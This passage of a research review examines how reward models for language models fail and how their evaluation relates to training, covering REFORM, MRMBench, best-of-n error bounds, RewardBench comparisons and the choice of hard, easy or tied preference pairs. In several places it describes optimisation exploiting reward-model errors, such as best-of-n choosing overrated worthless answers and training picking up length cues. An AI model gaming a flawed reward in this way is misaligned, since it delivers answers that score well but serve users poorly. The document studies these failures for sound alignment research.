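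Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with prompting a language model to change named attributes. REFORM was better than the other methods at finding good answers with low scores and about as good at finding bad answers with high scores. When REFORM could choose from ten or more tokens, it found more of these bad answers, but the text was less readable.

It is hard to infer the cause of a failure from the examples. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's preferred answer suggests glitter and scores 3.23, while the other suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.73. REFORM produced a rambling refusal with garbled words, which scored −3.56. Pathmanathan and Huang class this as a failure on a verbose answer. But a short, clear refusal might have scored just as low, since the preferred answer went along with the prank. The garbled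 text may also deserve a low score. They acknowledge that their method finds failures without explaining them.

Retraining gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers selected the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ordered most confidently, and used them to generate examples that the model misjudged. They added these examples to the original data with corrected labels and trained a new reward model from scratch. To test it, they used another language model to pad answers or to capitalise, repeat or misspell harmful words. On average, the new model lost less accuracy under these changes than the original, although it did slightly worse with capitalisation.

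The improvement suggests that gaps in the training data caused some of the failures. More data alone probably doesn't explain it, because a competing method used about seven times as many training pairs as REFORM and was less robust. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, those drops amount to about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. Training the existing reward model further on only the new pairs reduced accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5 percent, close to guessing.

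### Several qualities in one score

A reward model may recognise each of an answer's qualities but combine them badly. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scores a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, incorrect one at −0.92. The order is right, but the scores don't show whether correctness or brevity decided it, and they are just as ambiguous when the order is wrong.

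Huo and colleagues' benchmark, MRMBench, therefore examines the internal numbers from which a reward model computes its score. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a simple classifier to predict labels for six qualities from these numbers. The easy version has two labels for each quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. The table gives accuracy on the hard version for four models.

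| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 71.8% | 51.5% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.8% | 72.8% | 47.0% | 72.6% | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 70.1% | 68.6% | 43.8% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 66.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79.3% | 71.7% | 28.2% | 21.4% | 38.2% | 62.5% |

No model does best on all six qualities. GPM leads on harmlessness and correctness, Eurus on helpfulness, and Tulu on complexity and verbosity. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to capture all six at once.

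Some of the scores probably reflect the classifiers more than the reward models. RM-Mistral-7B scores 21.4 percent on coherence, which is worse than guessing among three labels. The much smaller RM-Gemma-2B has nearly the same results on correctness, coherence and complexity, as would happen if both models' classifiers kept giving a single label. On the easy version, five of the 16 models score exactly 90.9 percent on complexity, which may be the share of the most common label.

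The drop between versions is also hard to interpret. GPM's average falls from 79.6 percent on the easy version to 67.0 percent on the hard one, but the hard version has three labels instead of two, which would make it harder even if the distinctions were no subtler.

Unlike a list of misordered pairs, MRMBench can show that a reward model has information about a quality, but it doesn't show that the model's score uses that information. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may neglect some qualities, or that current training methods may balance them poorly. They varied the amount of training data but not the mix of qualities in it, so neither explanation has been tested.

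## Whether hard pairs matter when the reward is used for training

Researchers may concentrate on hard pairs because they believe that accuracy on these pairs predicts how well a reward model will work in use, or because they believe that hard pairs are the best ones to train on. Either belief could be true without the other.

### When a wrong ordering does harm

If a system uses a reward model to choose between two answers and the model ranks them wrongly, the chosen answer is worse by the difference in their true quality. That difference is close to zero when the answers are almost equally good, but it can be large when only their reward scores are close.

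The most harmful errors are those that overrate an answer, because best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a language model writes ten answers to a prompt. Nine are good, with true quality from 8.0 to 8.8 in steps of 0.1, and the tenth is worthless, with a quality of 0. Reward model A gives the worthless answer the lowest score but reverses the order of the other nine. Reward model B orders the nine correctly but gives the worthless answer the highest score.

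| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 9 of 45 (20%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Quality of the selected answer | 8.0 | 0 |

Model A's 36 small errors cost 0.8 points of quality. Model B makes one confident error, which affects nine pairs and costs 8.8 points.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the error matters too. Suppose an answer scores 1 point higher than equally good alternatives. With a penalty weight β of 0.05, ideal training would multiply the odds of that answer by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. An answer that the starting model writes once in a million attempts could become the trained model's usual answer. Real training stops far short of this, but it can still expose errors on answers too rare to appear in a test set.

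### What pairwise accuracy guarantees in best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out how errors on pairs affect the selected answer. Their pairwise error, ε, is the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about two answers drawn at random from the language model. They judge the selected answer by its win rate, the probability that it is truly better than another random answer from the same model. Compared with any other language model that someone might hope to match, best-of-n falls short in win rate by at most a constant times

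N · ε · log(1/ε) + D

where N is the number of answers sampled. D measures how hard it is to match the other model by sampling, and it shrinks as N grows. More samples therefore make good answers easier to find but also give the reward model more chances to pick one it overrates.

A variation on the invented example shows the second effect. The quality of ordinary answers is now spread evenly between 8 and 9, and one answer in a hundred is worthless. Model A scores ordinary answers at random but always ranks worthless ones last. Model B ranks the ordinary answers in perfect order but always places worthless ones above them. The table gives the average quality of the selected answer.

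| Answers sampled | Model A (51% accuracy) | Model B (98% accuracy) | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.50 | 8.45 | 8.80 |
| 16 | 8.50 | 7.61 | 8.94 |
| 64 | 8.50 | 4.72 | 8.98 |

Model B misorders only 2 percent of random pairs, yet with 64 samples it selects a worthless answer 47 percent of the time.

Sriraman and Block prove that, for win rate, no other way of using the same samples and scores has a much better worst case than best-of-n with a well-chosen N. They also propose a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the samples, with M fixed in advance. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. With 64 samples and M = 10, the variant would pick from model B's seven highest-scoring answers, which would raise the average quality from 4.72 to about 8.1.

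They also prove that a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee high average quality, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. If the system selects a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, changing that answer's true quality from 0 to −1,000 lowers the average by 10 points but changes the win rate by at most 1 percentage point.

Accuracy on a failure slice can't replace ε in the formula, because the slice is not a random sample of the language model's answers.

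### How well benchmark scores have predicted results

In September 2024, Frick, Li and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with people's opinions of language models trained using those reward models (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Nine reward models each scored the same 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each model's scores to build training pairs for a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in comparisons among the trained copies and three unmodified models.

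Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between reward models' accuracy on a separate set of human preferences and the ratings of the language models they helped train. The correlation rose to 0.80 for accuracy in each reward model's weaker categories, such as mathematics for one model and coding for another. They suggest that training can exploit any area where a reward model is weak. This is weak evidence that performance on difficult material predicts the results of training. With only nine reward models, the 95 percent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 means very little.

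A high score on a hard test didn't guarantee that a reward model was useful for training either. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average on RM-Bench in 2024, but the language model trained with it was rated 1176, compared with 1178 before that training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the final ratings.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger comparison for RewardBench 2, with separate tests of best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose one of 16 answers to each question in seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Factuality scores predicted the results best, while scores in the Focus and Ties categories predicted them less well, perhaps because none of the benchmarks directly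 tested those skills.

The reward models ranged from weak to strong, which tends to raise a correlation, so the correlation of 0.87 is a less useful guide for choosing between two strong ones. It also doesn't show that RewardBench 2 predicts well because its pairs are hard. RewardBench 2 is much harder than the original RewardBench, where leading models score at least 20 points higher, but Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well.

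Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand, with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models led to worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO.

Two other factors mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, such as Llama Instruct for one and Tulu for the other. They also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. For these reasons, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the finished model. Their results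 use the best checkpoint from each run, so they don't show how much damage each reward model would do if training ran too long.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues that found this spread affects reinforcement learning. A reward model could order every pair correctly by a tiny margin and be perfect for best-of-n, yet those near-ties could give reinforcement learning a very weak signal and slow training.

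### The failure-aware study's retraining test

Patel and colleagues tested their recovered rewards by using them for reinforcement learning. They trained SmolLM2-360M, one of the study's four small language models, with three different rewards and measured how often its continuations were toxic:

| Reward used for training | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| True reward, from the toxicity classifier | 4% |
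| Recovered by the failure-aware method | About 6% |
| Recovered by the ordinary method | About 9% |

The failure-aware reward closed about three-fifths of the gap between the ordinary method and the true reward. Patel and colleagues also report that it helped the language model refuse requests correctly. They attribute the improvement to clearer distinctions on difficult pairs.

The test can't show that hard pairs matter in training, because the two recovered rewards probably differ in other ways. In the study's comparison on online comments, which used a different language model, the failure-aware reward was 5.4 points more accurate overall. A reward that is better on all kinds of text should reduce toxicity more, whatever its accuracy on near-ties. The study also doesn't report slice accuracy for the rewards used in retraining.

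The scale of the scores could also explain part of the gain, because the failure-aware method's wider margins may stretch the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A reward with larger scores could therefore reduce toxicity further just by changing the language model more. Patel and colleagues don't mention putting the rewards on a common scale. They also don't say whether the failure-aware reward came from the margin rule or from the label rule, which uses toxicity labels that the ordinary method doesn't have.

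A more convincing experiment would compare rewards that have the same scale and the same accuracy on the full set but different accuracy on near-ties. It would also include a control that gives the extra training weight to random pairs instead of failures. If the control reduced toxicity just as much, the choice of failures would not explain the reduction.

### Easy pairs can be better for training

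Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues found in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* that easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones in training reward models, in DPO and in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth, and called a pair easy if the oracle scored the preferred answer much higher than the other. The advantage of easier pairs was largest for small base models and remained when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20 percent of pairs often worked as well as the full dataset, or better, with a fifth of the training compute.

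One possible reason is that answers in easy pairs usually differ more. The earlier argument for near-ties compared pairs with similar feature differences. When those differences vary, the information that a pair gives about the weight of a feature is proportional to

p(1 − p) · x²

where p is again the true probability of the labelled preference and x is the difference between the answers in that feature. If the answers are close because they hardly differ, x² is tiny. The next table assumes that the reward depends on a single feature with a true weight of 1, so that x equals the true gap.

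| True gap | p(1 − p) | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

A pair provides the most information when its gap is about 2.4, and it then provides the same amount as 44 pairs with a gap of 0.2. At larger gaps, each pair adds less because its outcome is more predictable.

When several features matter, some near-ties are still very informative. If one answer is accurate but dull and the other is lively but contains a mistake, a close vote shows how much people value accuracy compared with style. A close vote between two answers that ask almost the same follow-up question doesn't provide this information.

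Other studies measure difficulty with the model they are training instead of an oracle, and they disagree about what to do with hard pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward, which is calculated from a language model's probabilities before and after training.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) recommends dropping difficult pairs, which it identifies by their high loss when held out from training. Dropping them improved DPO for all four language models and both datasets in the study. The order of the remaining pairs made little difference. Difficult pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, a dataset with known labelling errors, than in a cleaner one, so wrong labels probably explain part of the result. The paper also argues that some pairs are too difficult for a given model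 to learn from, and that the model's capacity determines this limit.

Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, attribute such contradictions to the use of a single margin. A separate reward model can estimate how far apart two answers should score, and the language model's implicit reward shows how far apart it currently scores them. Their measure combines both margins to distinguish between pairs the language model has already learned and pairs it still has to learn.

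### Training on equally good answers

Pairs in which neither answer is better can also be useful. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add such ties to the training data to make a model rely less on surface cues. They first analyse why DPO learns these cues, and argue that more data of the original kind would not prevent it.

The analysis is easiest to follow with one real quality and one surface cue, length. Let m_q and m_l be the average advantage of the preferred answers in quality and length. Let V_q and V_l be the average squared differences, and C the average product of the two differences. When score gaps are small, training gives the features weights in the ratio

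quality : length = (V_l · m_q − C · m_l) : (V_q · m_l − C · m_q)

Suppose V_q and V_l are 1, C is 0.5, and the preferred answers are on average 0.06 units better and 0.04 units longer. The weights on quality and length are then in the ratio 0.04 to 0.01, so length gets a quarter as much weight as quality. Adding more pairs with the same averages would not change this ratio.

One important exception to the theorem is when people judge by quality alone and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. In this example, the preferred answers would then be only 0.03 units longer on average, and the weight on length would be exactly zero. The problem therefore arises only when choices depart from that model, for instance because people also judge by length.

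A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in surface cues, with each labelled as preferred half the time. In the example, ties increase V_l but add nothing to the average advantages or to the link between length and quality. Adding as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, with the same spread in length, raises V_l from 1 to 2. The ratio becomes 0.10 to 0.01, so the relative weight on length falls from a quarter to a tenth.

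How much a tie helps training depends on the gap m between the model's two scores. With balanced labels, the loss on a tie is the average of −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), and its slope is ½ · tanh(m/2). The slope is 0.45 at a gap of 3, 0.23 at a gap of 1 and zero when the scores are equal, so a tie that the model already scores equally provides no training signal. If the same pair had a single fixed label, as in an ordinary dataset, the slope would be one half and training would push the two scores apart.

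In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) select the ties with the largest score gaps. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the answers differ, this is the best rule that uses only the gaps. Some individual ties can still increase reliance on surface cues.

They tried the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a small fixed random term determine which hotel is better. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, tend to favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. To make a tie, they copied the preferred hotel and replaced the seven details. In the other task, the safer answer is always preferred, and it usually has more emojis in training but fewer in the test.

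| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. In both tasks the researchers knew which features were irrelevant, so they could make ties without judging the answers. For ordinary chatbot answers, someone would first have to establish that two answers are equally good. Using a reward model's own near-ties instead would help little, because they have almost no score gap to correct.

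### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because "hard" can mean either that the true difference between the two responses is small or that the model scores the pair poorly. The table separates these two meanings.

| True difference | Model's scores | Likely effect of training on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Clearly right | Little change |
| Large | Wrong or nearly tied | Corrects a real mistake |
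| Small | Nearly tied | Mostly adds noise, unless large differences cancel out |
| None | Far apart | Weakens a surface cue, if the labels are balanced |

The easy pairs that Wibisono and colleagues use come from the first two rows, while the failures that Patel and colleagues select come mainly from the second and third. Both studies could be right if the most useful pairs are in the second row, where people see a clear difference and the model misses it. This would also explain why the failure-aware method needed a moderate share of toxic-to-harmless pairs to outperform the ordinary one.

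Failure selection handles the last row badly because it picks a pair of equally good responses with a large score gap only when the label happens to contradict the model. The selected labels are therefore no longer balanced, and giving those pairs extra weight could push the model towards the opposite bias, such as favouring short answers instead of long ones.

Timing may also matter. Patel and colleagues select failures from the start of training, when the model still gets many clear pairs wrong. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* drops pairs that remain difficult for a trained model, and these probably include a larger share of wrong labels and close calls.

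The conflict with *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* is harder to explain, because that paper also uses a trained model to measure difficulty but keeps the hard pairs. Researchers could test these explanations by having several people carefully relabel a sample of pairs, sorting the pairs into the four rows, and training copies of the same model on equal numbers of pairs from each row.
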